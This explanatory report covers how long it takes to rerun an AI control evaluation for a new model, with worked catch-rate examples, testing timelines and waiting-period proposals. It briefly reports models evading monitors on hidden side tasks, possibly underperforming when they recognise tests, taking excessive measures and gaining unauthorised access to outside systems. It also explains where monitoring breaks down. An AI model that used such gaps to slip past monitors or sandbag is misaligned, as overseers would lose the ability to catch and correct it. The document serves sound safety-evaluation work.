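# Time and effort needed to rerun an AI control evaluation for a newly trained model

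## What an AI control evaluation measures and why a new model requires another

An AI control evaluation measures how well safeguards would prevent serious harm if the AI model they constrain were trying to cause it. Such tests matter most for AI agents, which are models that work through long tasks with software tools and little human help. AI companies now give agents much of their own programming and research to do. An agent doing this work could in principle corrupt an experiment, leave a hidden flaw in a program or copy data out of the company. Testers assume that the model would try to cause harm because no existing method can establish for certain that it would not.

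The resulting estimate applies only to one model under one set of safeguards. If a company replaces that model with a newly trained one, the estimate may no longer hold, even if the safeguards are unchanged. The leading companies release new models several times a year.

### How control differs from capability and propensity

Grey and Segerie (2025), in *Safety by Measurement*, a survey of AI safety testing, compare control evaluations with two other kinds of test. A capability evaluation measures what a model can do when testers push it to its limit, and a propensity evaluation measures what it tends to do by default. Suppose a coding agent can write a well-hidden flaw into a program but almost never does so unprompted. The first test would detect the ability and the second would show that the agent rarely uses it, but neither would show whether the company's reviewers would find such a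 flaw before the program ran. A control evaluation tests this. Grey and Segerie express the result as the probability that a model trying its hardest to cause harm would succeed.

METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* covers similar ground for the AI agents in use inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR, an independent organisation that evaluates advanced AI, sorted its evidence into means, motive and opportunity. Opportunity here is whether a harmful attempt could succeed given the safeguards. METR concluded that the agents plausibly had all three for starting a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission, but lacked the means to make one highly robust.

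The arithmetic behind the distinction is simple. Anthropic's *Alignment Risk Update* (2026), published in April about the model Claude Mythos Preview, starts from the point that harm requires both an attempt and a success:

*chance of harm = chance that the model attempts it × chance that the attempt succeeds*

A control evaluation estimates only the second factor and treats the first as 1. Its result is therefore pessimistic, not a forecast, and good behaviour elsewhere cannot improve a weak result. The two factors can move in opposite directions. For example, Anthropic judged Mythos Preview to be its best-aligned model so far, yet rated the overall risk as very low but higher than for earlier models, which were less capable and worked with less autonomy.

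### Attackers, defenders and alarms

In a control evaluation, defenders build a protocol and a red team attacks it. The protocol is the full set of safeguards around the model: monitoring, review, permissions and the response to alarms. The red team can be people, AI systems or both. In an early experiment that Grey and Segerie describe, the defenders had OpenAI's GPT-4 solve programming problems and checked its answers with the weaker GPT-3.5 and a simulated human reviewer. The red team then took GPT-4's place and tried to get malicious code past these checks.

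A red team's attacks can stand in for the model's own because the red team has the easier job. It knows every safeguard, can spend weeks on a plan that a model would have to improvise, and can try again after failing, whereas a company would probably shut down a model it caught once. Grey and Segerie conclude that red-team attacks probably mark an upper limit on what a scheming model could manage. This conclusion depends heavily on elicitation, the work of getting a model to show the most it can do at a given task. If the red team draws out less skill than the model has, the estimated upper limit may be too low.

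The defenders leave most of the reading to a monitor, an automated system that scores how suspicious the model's activity looks. They choose a suspicion threshold, and the protocol stops any action that scores above it or flags it for review. People or trusted systems then examine the flagged actions, up to the audit budget, which is the amount of flagged activity they can review in a given time.

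That limit is tight in practice. Anthropic scanned roughly 481 million of its transcripts for signs that models had reached the internet during tests and training. The first automated pass flagged 9.2 million of them, about 2%, which was still far too many for people to read, so Anthropic ran a second automated pass. For everyday internal use, Anthropic reported in April that its two monitors flagged 1% and 1.2% of the traffic they covered, that further automated filters reduced the number of flags, and that researchers read about 50 transcripts a week. The blog rud.is (2026) gives the same weekly figure in its discussion of Anthropic's August risk report.

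The result also depends on what happens after an alarm, because detecting an attack too late does not prevent it. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes a fast response that the company built for its test environments after its models had gained unauthorised access to outside systems. When a classifier flags an attempt to break out, it blocks the action before it runs, ends the task and alerts a person. Monitoring of everyday internal agents is usually slower. *Evaluating Offline Monitoring of Internal AI Agents*, from the AI governance research centre GovAI, explains that reviewers see these agents' actions only after they have been carried out. Staff can then look for similar cases and reverse a bad code change, but they cannot undo a data leak. Anthropic acknowledged in its April update that it had not evaluated how well its follow-up investigations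 work.

### An example: 100,000 tasks and 500 checks

A hypothetical company has an internal coding agent that completes 100,000 tasks a day, of which reviewers can check 500. The assumed review capacity is generous, since it amounts to 3,500 tasks a week, compared with about 50 at Anthropic.

If the reviewers picked tasks at random, any single attack would have a 0.5% chance of coming before a human eye. The monitor exists to improve those odds. Suppose the company sets the suspicion threshold so that 0.5% of harmless tasks score above it. That share is the false positive rate, the share of harmless activity that the monitor flags, and here it produces about 500 flags a day, just enough to fill the audit budget. Suppose also that 80% of the red team's attacks score above the threshold and that reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they read, early enough to stop them. The catch rate, the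 share of attacks that the protocol detects or stops in time, is then

*0.80 flagged × 1.00 reviewed × 0.90 recognised = 0.72*

The evaluation's result is thus a catch rate of 72%, with a false positive rate of 0.5% and 500 reviews a day, against attacks as strong as this red team could produce. The catch rate has to be read with these qualifications, because a company could reach a 100% flagging rate by flagging everything. Attack strength matters even more. In Anthropic's April figures, the same monitor flagged every synthetic transcript of dangerous behaviour in one test set and almost nothing from the best attack strategy that a human tester had devised.

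GovAI objects that companies tend to publish only the first term of that product. A monitor may flag an attack that a later filter discards, so GovAI asks developers to report what share of their activity they monitor, what share of test attacks reaches a human, what share of those the reviewers escalate, and how long detection takes. Anthropic's April update includes one check of this kind on part of its pipeline. Staff mixed five test transcripts into a day's traffic, and the second stage surfaced four. With only five cases, the true rate could be below a third or close to 100%.

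The probability of serious harm also depends on how many attacks must succeed to cause it. In the example, 28% of attacks get through. If one success is enough, the probability is roughly 28%, provided the attacks would work when nobody stops them. If the harm takes three successes before the first catch, and the attempts are independent, the probability drops to 0.28³, or about 2%. Independence is an optimistic assumption, because a model that has found one gap can use it again. Grey and Segerie's example of a limit a developer might set is a chance of data theft below 0.1% over the whole life of a deployment. Monitoring that catches 72% of attacks falls far short of that by itself, so the developer would have to rely mainly on permissions that put the data out of the agent's reach.

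Such numbers serve as evidence in a safety case. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) defines a safety case as a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. A safety case also needs objectives and a scope. For the coding agent, the objective might be a ceiling on the yearly chance of serious harm, and the scope would be the model, its tasks and its permissions. Buhl and colleagues sketch a case that allows for a certain amount of improvement through better prompting, better tools and additional training. Once the system has used up that allowance, the case expires and the developer must prepare a new one.

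### What changes with the model and what stays

The 72% depends partly on the kinds of task the company assigns, the permissions it grants, the number and expertise of its reviewers, the monitor, and the procedure after an alarm. These stay in place when the company replaces the model. The figure also depends on traits that come with each model, mainly its skill at attacking, the style and length of its ordinary work, and its awareness of tests.

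Attack skill is the most obvious property that can change with a new model. Grey and Segerie point out that a protocol can pass a control evaluation for different reasons. Hard barriers may make the attack impossible, monitoring may catch it, or the model may lack the skill to carry it out. A pass that depends on lack of skill lasts only until a more skilful model arrives. Anthropic measured a shift of this kind with SHADE-Arena, which tests whether a model can complete a hidden side task without a monitor noticing. On runs with long written reasoning, the success rate rose from about 0% for earlier models to about 3.8% for Mythos Preview. A second, unpublished test showed no clear change, and Anthropic still calls the ability low. But a protocol whose designers assumed that models would almost never succeed would now face roughly one success in 26 tries.

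Changes in the style and length of ordinary work are easier to overlook, but they can lower the catch rate even when the safeguards and the quality of the attacks stay the same. Suppose the new coding agent writes longer and less familiar code, and 1.2% of its harmless tasks now score above the old threshold. The monitor flags 1,200 tasks a day, and the reviewers still read 500. If they choose among the flags at random, a flagged attack has a 42% chance of being read, and the catch rate falls from 72% to 0.80 × 0.42 × 0.90, or about 30%. Detection rates also varied with transcript length in Anthropic's tests, and newer agents take on tasks that last hours or days.

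Evaluation awareness, a model's ability to tell that it is being tested and to act differently because of it, can make a control evaluation's results unreliable. A model that recognises the red team's exercise might attack badly on purpose, making the protocol look stronger than it is. Anthropic thought Mythos Preview could probably tell that the hidden-task tests were tests. The company considered deliberate underperformance unlikely but could not rule it out, and was less confident about this than it had been for previous models.

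Replacing the model can also affect the rest of the setup. The suspicion threshold is part of the protocol, but its right value depends on how the model's work scores. Even if the reviewers are the same people, they recognised 90% of the old model's attacks and may recognise a different share of the new model's. The tasks and permissions can change too, because companies tend to trust a better model with more, as Anthropic did when it gave Mythos Preview wider permissions and less frequent supervision. Changes to the setup can also call for new tests without a new model. UK AISI's *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, written in 2024 by the British government's AI testing institute, lists new tools, fine-tuning for a particular field and longer context windows (the amount of text a model can take in at once) as reasons to test again.

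Evaluations could be run on a schedule instead of for each release. Anthropic's (2025) pilot report on sabotage risk covered a single model, Claude Opus 4, whereas METR assessed whole companies and designed the exercise to be repeated periodically. A schedule is easier to plan around, but it leaves a gap whenever a stronger model is deployed between rounds, and METR expected the risk it had measured to grow substantially within months.

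### The four jobs of a rerun

For the company with the coding agent, repeating the evaluation comes down to four jobs:

1. **Deciding what carries over.** The team goes through the old safety case and marks which evidence depended on the old model. A permission that blocks access to customer data probably still blocks it. The 72% does not survive.
2. **Measuring attack ability.** The red team finds out how well the new model can attack when it tries, which means fresh elicitation and some check that the model is not holding back.
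3. **Resetting the suspicion threshold and the audit budget.** The team runs the monitor over the new model's harmless work and over the new attacks, then picks a threshold that 500 reviews a day can support, or pays for more reviewers.
4. **Testing the whole protocol.** The red team attacks the complete arrangement, including the human reviewers and the response to alarms, and the team counts what gets through.

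The jobs can partly overlap. A team can collect harmless work for the third job while the red team does the second, but it cannot choose a sensible threshold until the new attacks exist, and it would have to repeat a full test that used the wrong threshold. A team can also start before training ends by working on a checkpoint, a version of the model saved during training, but the final model may behave differently. With Mythos Preview, all the severe incidents that Anthropic observed, in which the model took excessive measures to finish a difficult task, involved earlier versions that had not yet received some of the most effective corrective training.

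## How long safety testing of a new model takes today

No AI company or outside evaluator has published how long it takes to repeat a complete control evaluation for a new model. The nearest figures come from other safety testing, mainly the capability tests that outside organisations run shortly before a release. These figures probably underestimate the time a control evaluation would take, because most of these testers tested only the model itself and so had no suspicion threshold to reset and no human reviewers to test.

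### What "three weeks of testing" can mean

Published figures mix four different lengths of time. Preparation happens before testers get access to the model, while they recruit specialists, write tasks and build the software that runs them. Access time is the period in which testers can use the model. Working time is what they spend on the tests, and it means little without the number of testers, since a large team does far more work in three weeks than one person does. The fourth period, after the tests, covers analysis, review by the company and publication.

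METR had access to OpenAI's GPT-5 for at most four weeks before its release, and reported that the evaluation itself took three weeks. It received its first checkpoint of the model on 10 July 2025 and shared preliminary results on 1 August, and OpenAI released the model on 7 August. These dates come from miclchen's *Pre-Deployment Safety Testing Timelines for Frontier AI Models*, a compilation that quotes METR's reports and developers' system cards, the safety documents that accompany a model. Claude Opus 4.6 did the research for the compilation, and miclchen spot-checked and corrected the results.

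Microsoft's red team worked on the same model for several weeks with more than 70 experts. Seventy people working full time for three weeks would put in about four person-years. If most of them worked only a few hours a week, the total would be a small fraction of that.

Preparation can outlast everything else. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to test GPT-4 in August 2022, about seven months before the release.

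### The record of outside testing

The table lists the main durations miclchen found and the document in which each first appeared. CAISI is the US government's AI testing centre, and SecureBio is a biosecurity organisation.

| Model and release | Tester | Reported time | What the figure measures | Original document |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, May 2024 | Outside red teamers | About 2.5 months | Start of red-teaming to release (inferred from dates) | System card |
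| o1-preview, September 2024 | METR | 6 days | Access to end of evaluation | METR's report |
| GPT-4.5, February 2025 | METR | 7 days | Access to an earlier checkpoint | System card |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, February 2025 | METR | 1 week | Most of the work | METR's report |
| o3 and o4-mini, April 2025 | METR | 15 days, or three weeks | Work | System card (15 days), METR's report (three weeks) |
| GPT-5, August 2025 | METR | 3 weeks | Evaluation | METR's report |
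| Claude Sonnet 4.5, September 2025 | UK AISI | 7 days | Start of access to release | System card |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, November 2025 | METR | 2 weeks | Evaluation | METR's report |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | UK AISI | 8 days | Testing | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.5, November 2025 | CAISI | 1 week | Window, with at least 2–3 days of red-teaming | System card |
| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | UK AISI | 3 working days | Testing window | System card |
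| Claude Opus 4.6, February 2026 | CAISI | 1 week | Window | System card |
| GPT-5.5, April 2026 | SecureBio | 8 days | Biology tests on two checkpoints | System card |

Some of the differences may arise because some figures count working days and others count calendar days. The two figures for o3 and o4-mini agree if OpenAI counted working days, since 15 working days make three weeks. UK AISI's eight days on Opus 4.5 began on a Thursday, so they included six working days if they were calendar days. Even so, that is about twice the three working days spent on its successor, Opus 4.6, which Anthropic released ten weeks later.

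The recorded testing times do not decline steadily, though. METR had about a week with each of two models in February 2025, then three weeks with GPT-5 that summer and two with GPT-5.1-Codex-Max in the autumn. Many developers disclose no durations, so the table can't give an industry average. The testers were also asking different questions about different models. miclchen's record ends with GPT-5.5, but outside testing has continued, and METR's *Progress Report* (2026) lists a pre-deployment evaluation of GPT-5.6 Sol.

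Some testers told Axios that they now get far less time before a release, in some cases days where they used to get weeks (*The people testing AI for danger can't keep up*, July 2026). They also said that several testers may share one connection to the model, with a cap on how much they can run through it, and that they reach the cap before they finish.

Suppose a test plan needs 10,000 runs and such a cap limits the tester to 800 a day. The runs alone would take 12.5 days, however many people the tester employs. In an eight-day window, the tester would complete 6,400 runs, or 64% of the plan, with no time left to repeat a failed run or follow up an odd result. A company testing its own model can avoid this limit by giving its testers more computing capacity, which is one reason an internal rerun might go faster than the record of outside testing suggests.

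### Apollo's decision on Claude Opus 4.6

More access does not help much if the tests don't yet exist. Apollo Research, an independent evaluation organisation, received checkpoints of Claude Opus 4.6 on 24 and 26 January 2026, and Anthropic released the model on 5 February. Apollo has indicated that it had less time for testing than those dates suggest. It declined to give a formal assessment because, according to Anthropic's system card as quoted by miclchen, it would have had to develop experiments and expected this to take a significant amount of time.

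A longer window would therefore have helped Apollo mainly by giving its staff time to build the experiments. A company repeating a control evaluation can have the same problem if its old attack tasks are too easy for the new model or no longer reveal much about it. It would then have to write new tasks before useful testing could start, and the durations in the table don't include that work.

Writing the tests can also be expensive. Chris Canal, who runs the evaluation company EquiStamp, told Axios about a request for a harder version of a well-known cybersecurity test, one built on serious software flaws that nobody has made public. Information about one such flaw can cost $50,000 to $100,000.

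The table mostly measures time before public release, but a control evaluation may be needed sooner, because the coding agent in the earlier example could do harm from its first day of work inside the company. Apollo's chief executive, Marius Hobbhahn, argues in the Axios article that outside testing should begin during training, because a misaligned model could already cause harm then or during internal tests.

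### METR's assessment of four companies

METR's Frontier Risk Report, which covered agents at four companies, is the closest published case to a full assessment of internal safeguards. METR gives a four-week assessment window, from 16 February to 16 March 2026. It published the report on 19 May, 92 days after the window opened and 64 days after it closed.

During those 64 days, METR wrote a private report for each company, the companies decided which confidential facts METR could disclose, and METR then wrote the public version. It sent the companies a draft one week before the planned publication date, to notify them rather than to ask for approval. A company running a similar assessment for its own use could skip most of the negotiation over disclosure but would still need the analysis, so the whole process would probably take between four and thirteen weeks.

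Dividing the four weeks by four would give a misleading time per company, because METR could use the same tests on several companies' models, and the companies supplied much of the evidence about how they used and monitored their agents. METR's other inputs included six benchmarks, eight open-ended challenge tasks, public information and earlier research. The four-week figure doesn't clearly account for the time spent preparing any of these inputs.

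The clearest figure for staff effort covers only part of a control evaluation. One METR staff member spent three weeks red-teaming a subset of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new weaknesses. An Anthropic employee had initiated the work separately from the risk assessment, and METR added the findings to its report. The red-teaming did not produce a catch rate for a particular model, which a rerun has to deliver.

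METR called the exercise a pilot and thanked company staff for substantial effort on a process that had no established template. A second round should take less effort. METR tentatively planned a similar exercise for late 2026, but no second timing is available yet to compare with the first. METR's large assessment from that autumn, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), covered only Anthropic and addressed a different question, how much AI was speeding up research there.

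### How long outside review takes afterwards

Reviews of companies' own risk reports have also appeared well after the models were released. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and METR (2026) published its review of the 11 February version of the model's sabotage risk report on 12 March, five weeks after the release. METR (2026) published its review of a section of Anthropic's February general risk report on 8 May.

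The gaps were no shorter later in the year. METR's *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) covers part of an August report and was published on 20 October, at least seven weeks after it. The reviewers describe their review as relatively lightweight and based it on the report alone. Anthropic could veto publication, but it made no redactions and the reviewers kept their conclusions. None of these gaps measures working time, because the reviewers may have started late or waited for answers.

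Such delays matter when the outside reviewer disagrees with the company. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) covered the models Anthropic had on 15 July. METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from them was low, but thought they might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. METR published the review on 5 November, 113 days after 15 July. By then, a company that releases several models a year could have moved its internal work to another model.

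Closer access may shorten the process. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (15 October 2026) announced that a METR team had started to receive access similar to an employee's. *アンソロピック、第三者評価機関METRの6人に社員並みの社内権限 リスク分析の公表に拒否権持たず* (春夏冬, 2026) reports that the team has six members, who also have company hardware and a place to work. Evaluators who already know the systems and have working accounts can start on a new model sooner than those who must first arrange access, but they may still have to negotiate over what to publish. METR reported in its October assessment that Anthropic had redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster.

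### The times that rules and proposals set

The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, as quoted by miclchen, treats at least 20 business days (four weeks) as an appropriate evaluation time for most systemic risks and evaluation methods. The Code is voluntary, and developers can use it to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. AEF-1, a 2025 standard for AI evaluations, gives the same figure for substantially new systems. METR had access to GPT-5 for close to four weeks, while UK AISI had three working days on Opus 4.6. The Code's figure is for model evaluations in general, so it is not evidence that a control evaluation would fit into four weeks.

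Several recent proposals would restrict what a company may do with a new model for a set time. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), by Anthropic's chief executive, sets out principles for legislation, including a speed limit on using AI to build better AI. He suggested an initial wait of 60 to 90 days, and Anthropic adopted a 14-day version as an experiment. *Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026) proposes blocking nearly all internal use. *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* (Patel, 2026), by the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel, proposes an amendment that would give the public the model during the wait.

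| Proposal | Length | Start of the wait | What it blocks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's commitment | 14 days | End of training | Use of the model in research to improve future models |
| Amodei's proposed law | 60 to 90 days at first, with an agency able to extend it | End of training | The same use, for models with significantly greater capabilities |
| annawang | 10 days at first, possibly rising to 90 | Developer files a fingerprint of the model with an auditor | All internal use except safety testing |
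| Patel | At least 90 days | Public release | Use of the model to build its successor |

These waits differ greatly in how well they would ensure that a control evaluation happens before a model is used. Under Anthropic's commitment, the company could still give a new model other internal work on the first day, such as maintaining the company's software, before anyone had measured whether the safeguards could contain the model. annawang's rule would keep the model out of all such work. Patel's amendment requires early release because he wants developers to learn about alignment from public use. Any control evaluation would therefore have to happen before the 90 days began.

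If the wait began with an early checkpoint, it could end before the final model existed. To prevent this, annawang would tie the wait to the exact checkpoint the company wants to use, identified by a hash, a short code computed from the model's weights. Training could continue during the wait. annawang argues that blocking the next round of training as well would give developers a reason to submit fewer checkpoints for testing.

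### A fixed wait or a set of conditions

A fixed wait is easy to enforce because an auditor can compare a hash and a date without judging the quality of anybody's evidence. It also reduces the pressure to rush, because finishing the tests early does not bring the model into use any sooner. In an emergency, annawang would let the auditor release one named checkpoint early for one purpose, such as countering a model that is already doing damage.

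A company can meet a waiting-period rule without testing well. The company with the coding agent could wait 14 days, discover that its catch rate had dropped from 72% to 30%, and still have met the rule. The wait can also be too short to reveal a model's faults. annawang expects more capable models to have faults that take longer to surface, for example in long tasks or in large groups of agents, and so would lengthen the period over time.

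Under conditional release, the company keeps the model out of use until the safety case holds, so the time varies with the work. A team with good attack tasks ready might finish early, whereas a team in Apollo's situation with Opus 4.6 would face a long delay. Conditional release would therefore reward companies for preparing well, unlike a fixed waiting period.

But somebody has to decide when the evidence is good enough. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, written for the forecasting group AI Futures Project, Lifland (2026) expects contested judgement calls to be unavoidable given the present state of risk assessment. He wants governments to have the power to block a dangerous model, but he does not think pacing AI development should depend on those calls. The disagreement over Anthropic's July models supports his worry. METR and Anthropic agreed that the risk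 was low but disagreed about whether the models had crossed a threshold that Anthropic itself had set.

In *Comparing AI R&D compute caps and deployment lags*, elifland and romeo (2026) rate caps on the computing power that companies spend on AI research as about as good as waiting periods or slightly better, and would ideally combine the two. They are concerned with the overall speed of AI progress. A cap is less useful for a control evaluation because it reserves no time for testing any particular model.

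A minimum wait with conditions attached seems to suit control better. The minimum secures time for the tests even when a competitor has just released something, and the conditions ensure that a bad result still counts after the wait ends. Evaluators would still have to make judgement calls, but with at least some evidence.

### What a wait would cost

The main objection to waiting is delay. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) estimates this delay using the AI Futures Project's model of how AI might speed up its own development. In that model, a 60-day wait postpones superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, by 126 days, and a 14-day wait postpones it by 37 days.

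Gould and Bostock's 37-day delay is longer than a single wait because each important new model triggers another wait. It is still modest because researchers keep working with the best model already cleared for use, which is only slightly behind. A rougher calculation in Häggström (2026), *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, leaves out this continued work. It assumes six more generations of models and no progress during the waits, which gives 6 × 14 = 84 days, more than twice as long.

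Lifland reports similar results from the AI Futures Project's own work. A wait of 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by a median of about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about three and a half to five months. He assumes the rule starts in January 2027 and applies to every incremental improvement in a model, which he calls generous. Amodei's proposal covers only models with significantly greater capabilities, so it would apply less often and probably cause less delay.

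These numbers rest on forecasts that depend heavily on their assumptions. In *AI Takeoff*, ronbodkin (2026) built a variant of the AI Futures model that keeps its fixed projection of computing growth but assumes AI improves more slowly at judging whether a measured gain has real value. This is part of research taste, the judgement used to choose and interpret experiments. That change alone moves the forecast arrival of AI that outperforms top experts from June 2027 to February 2029. This 20-month shift is almost five times the 126 days, so the 126-day estimate is best read as a result about one model of AI progress.

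Four months looks like a small delay to someone worried about lost progress, but Gould and Bostock stress how little it helps, since Amodei had argued for the value of an extra year or two. Häggström considers even the longer waits far too short and wants companies to stop.

For a company already under a waiting rule, a rerun adds no delay if the tests fit inside the wait. Three weeks of red-teaming, the length of METR's partial test at Anthropic, would overrun a 14-day wait by a week. With a 60-day wait, it would leave 39 days for the other jobs and for fixing whatever the red team found.

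## Which results can be carried over from the previous model

A company can shorten a rerun by not repeating work that the new model does not affect. A safety case makes this possible because it ties each claim to particular evidence. Reynolds (2026), in *When Benchmark Inferences Do Not Compose*, argues that an update reopens only the steps of an argument whose object, conditions or assumptions it changes. Evaluators can often reuse task definitions, scoring procedures and evidence about unchanged parts of a workflow, but they need new evidence for claims about a model's outputs whenever the model has changed materially.

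Reynolds writes about projectibility, or whether a result about observed cases supports a particular claim about unobserved ones, such as the work of a different model. To judge this, an evaluator records the object tested, the population of cases, the conditions, the outcome and the period for each result. In the running example, the company's reviewers recognised 90% of the attacks they read. The object was the reviewers working on the old model's output, and the cases were attacks the red team had produced with that model. The conditions included the time allowed for each review, the outcome was recognition early enough to stop the attack, and the period was the weeks of the test.

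The evaluator then fills in the same five entries for the claim about the new model. Where the two sets differ, the company needs either new data or separate evidence that the difference is harmless. Until it has either, the claim is unresolved. Reynolds classes later versions of a legal research assistant the same way in a worked example, but the numbers in that example are invented, so it doesn't show how much work the method would save.

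### Sorting the old safety case

The table applies the method to an illustrative safety case for the coding agent.

| Claim | Evidence | What the evidence assumed | What to do for the new model |
|---|---|---|---|
| The agent's account has no right to open customer data | Access tests | Same permissions and tools | Keep, after confirming that the settings are the same |
| The attack tasks cover the serious harms the agent could cause | Review by the safety team | Same work and permissions | Keep the tasks, and add more if the agent gets new work |
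| The scoring rules separate successful attacks from failed ones | Hand-checked sample | New successes resemble those in the sample | Keep the rules, and hand-check some new results |
| 0.5% of harmless tasks score above the suspicion threshold | The old model's ordinary work | Same style and length of work | Redo |
| 80% of attacks score above the threshold | Attacks made with the old model | Same attack skill | Redo |
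| Reviewers can check 500 tasks a day | Staff records | Same reading time per task | Keep the staffing figure, and time some new reviews |
| Reviewers recognise 90% of the attacks they read | Reviews of the old model's attacks | Same mix and quality of attacks | Redo |
| Staff can stop an attack soon enough after an alarm | Timed drill | The agent works at the same speed | Keep if the speed is the same, otherwise repeat the drill |

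The numbers behind the 72% catch rate come from the three claims marked "redo", so the company still has to measure the new model's catch rate. Carrying results over mostly saves preparation, but Apollo's experience with Claude Opus 4.6 suggests that this saving can be large.

An access test shows that the account has no right to open the data, whichever model uses the account, but not that a more skilful model would be unable to get around the barrier. If the old safety case made that wider claim, the team should keep only the part about access rights and have the red team test the rest.

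The figure of 500 reviews a day depends on the model as well as the staff. If each review takes six minutes, 500 reviews take 50 hours. If the new model's tasks take nine minutes each to review, the same staff can review only 333 in that time.

### Accurate figures that give a wrong product

If the red team finds that the monitor also flags 80% of the new model's attacks, the company might keep the reviewers' 90%, since the reviewers are the same people, and multiply the two figures as before. Reynolds shows how such a calculation can fail even when both figures are accurate. In one of the paper's hypothetical cases, lawyers catch 90% of the defects in drafts by several AI systems. The systems with the highest benchmark scores err mostly by leaving out a relevant legal authority, which is hard to notice, while the weaker systems invent citations, which any reviewer catches. The 90% average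 is correct but overstates how well review works on the best systems.

The coding agent's reviewers could face the same problem. Suppose they recognise 98% of crude attacks and 58% of subtle ones. With the old model, 80% of the flagged attacks were crude, which gives the overall recognition rate of 90%. If only 30% of the new model's flagged attacks are crude, the reviewers recognise 70% overall. The catch rate falls from 72% to 56%, although the monitor flags as many attacks as before and the reviewers are no worse at recognising either kind.

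If the company kept its old results separately for crude and subtle attacks, it can calculate the 70% from the new mix. It would still need some trial reviews to check that the new model's subtle attacks are no harder to spot than the old model's. If it kept only the average, it has to retest the reviewers from scratch. Reynolds recommends keeping results for individual items, together with the prompts, tool settings, scoring decisions and exact version of the model. Keeping these records takes little effort and shortens the next evaluation.

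### How long the evidence lasts

*The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (Iacono, 2026) measured the age of the models tested in 40 empirical works from the year to 17 July 2026. The newest model in each work was a median of 281 days old at publication, and the middle half of the works ranged from 75 to 478 days. The median was 395 days for the 25 journal articles and 56 days for the 14 preprints. In 35 of the 40 works, at least one tested model family already had a public successor. Only three works clearly repeated any of their tests on a successor.

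Iacono chose the works for variety and coded them alone, so the counts don't describe the whole field. The counts also measure only delay. The title's "half-lives" is a metaphor, and Iacono doesn't estimate how quickly results stop being true.

Some claims go out of date faster than others. Iacono proposes, but has not validated, a scheme in which claims about what a current model can do are highly sensitive to a new release. Patterns of error may persist when scores change, and findings about people and institutions often last longer still. For the coding agent, the 80% flagging rate might not hold for the next model, but the finding that reviewers tend to miss subtle attacks might hold for several.

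A fixed expiry date for all these results would discard the scoring rules too early and could keep the flagging rate too long. A safety case could instead list the events that make each claim expire, such as a new checkpoint, wider permissions, a different monitor or a serious incident. A review date would still be useful in case a change goes unnoticed.

Lee, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems*, propose a way to keep a safety case current when the model changes. They explain that in traditional engineering the argument stays mostly fixed until the next design change or certification, whereas an outside supplier may update an AI model without telling the system's owner. One of their reusable argument patterns, continuous evolution, covers updates and redeployment. They connect the claims to live measurements and update the safety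 case with each new round of design or testing.

Live measurements would help check only some of the coding agent's claims. Nearly all its ordinary work is presumably harmless, so the daily number of flags would quickly show if the false positive rate rose above 0.5%. But ordinary traffic contains no known attacks to check the 80% figure against, so that figure could become badly wrong while every live measurement stayed normal.

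A company must also know which model its evidence describes. Only seven of Iacono's 40 works identified a model precisely enough to determine the version. Even careful testers can have this problem before a release. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) warn in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that a model may change significantly during a 20-business-day evaluation.

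### What existing rules allow developers to skip

The EU Code of Practice has the most detailed published rules on similar models. The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the part of the Code on the most severe risks, lets a developer test a model less if it is "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model. The reference model must normally have completed a full risk assessment with an acceptable result. Models on the market before the Code was published can also be reference models if the developer knows enough about them and has no other reason to think their risks are unacceptable.

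The new model then has to meet three conditions:

1. The developer foresees no materially different way in which the model could cause the harm in question.
2. The model scores no higher than the reference model on light benchmarks of general and risk-specific capabilities, apart from minor increases that do not materially raise the risk.
3. The developer knows of no difference in capabilities, propensities or safeguards that would materially raise the risk, and has no other grounds for concern.

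The developer must also leave a safety margin for measurement error and missing information. A model that qualifies needs no outside evaluation for that risk. In his talk *The EU Code of Practice*, Siméon Campos gives the example of a developer that trains Anthropic's Opus, Sonnet and Haiku models together. If the developer can show that Opus, the largest, is safe and applies similar safeguards to the other two, it has little left to do for them.

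The provision will rarely help with a new flagship model, which normally scores higher than its predecessor. A model that qualifies can still have a worse catch rate. Suppose the company switches its coding agent to a smaller, cheaper model that scores below the old one on every benchmark but writes in a less familiar style. That style could lead to extra flags and cut the catch rate sharply, as in the earlier example. The condition about other grounds for concern would cover this only if somebody had measured the flag rate.

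If a reference model loses its status, the developer has six months to find another or complete the testing it skipped. By then, the developer might have already replaced the model that relied on the reference model.

The Code also lets developers reuse parts of a model's own earlier assessments that are still appropriate. They must update their report on the model when its capabilities, propensities or affordances (roughly, its tools and access) change materially, and after serious incidents or findings that undermine the old tests. If developers deliberately change a model on the market, they must finish the new assessment before releasing the change. Developers must also send an updated report on their most capable models at least every six months, unless nothing relevant has changed, a more capable model is less than a month away, or the model counts as similarly safe.

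OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* follows this schedule with a slightly different exception. Every six months, the company decides whether to update the report on its most capable models, and it considers an update unnecessary if their capabilities haven't materially changed. The Code's exception also requires that propensities and affordances have stayed the same. This is safer for control, because an agent that gains access to another company system has new affordances even if its capabilities are unchanged. However, OpenAI treats a new use or integration that materially increases risk as a separate reason to update. It may also run lighter tests when it releases an updated model.

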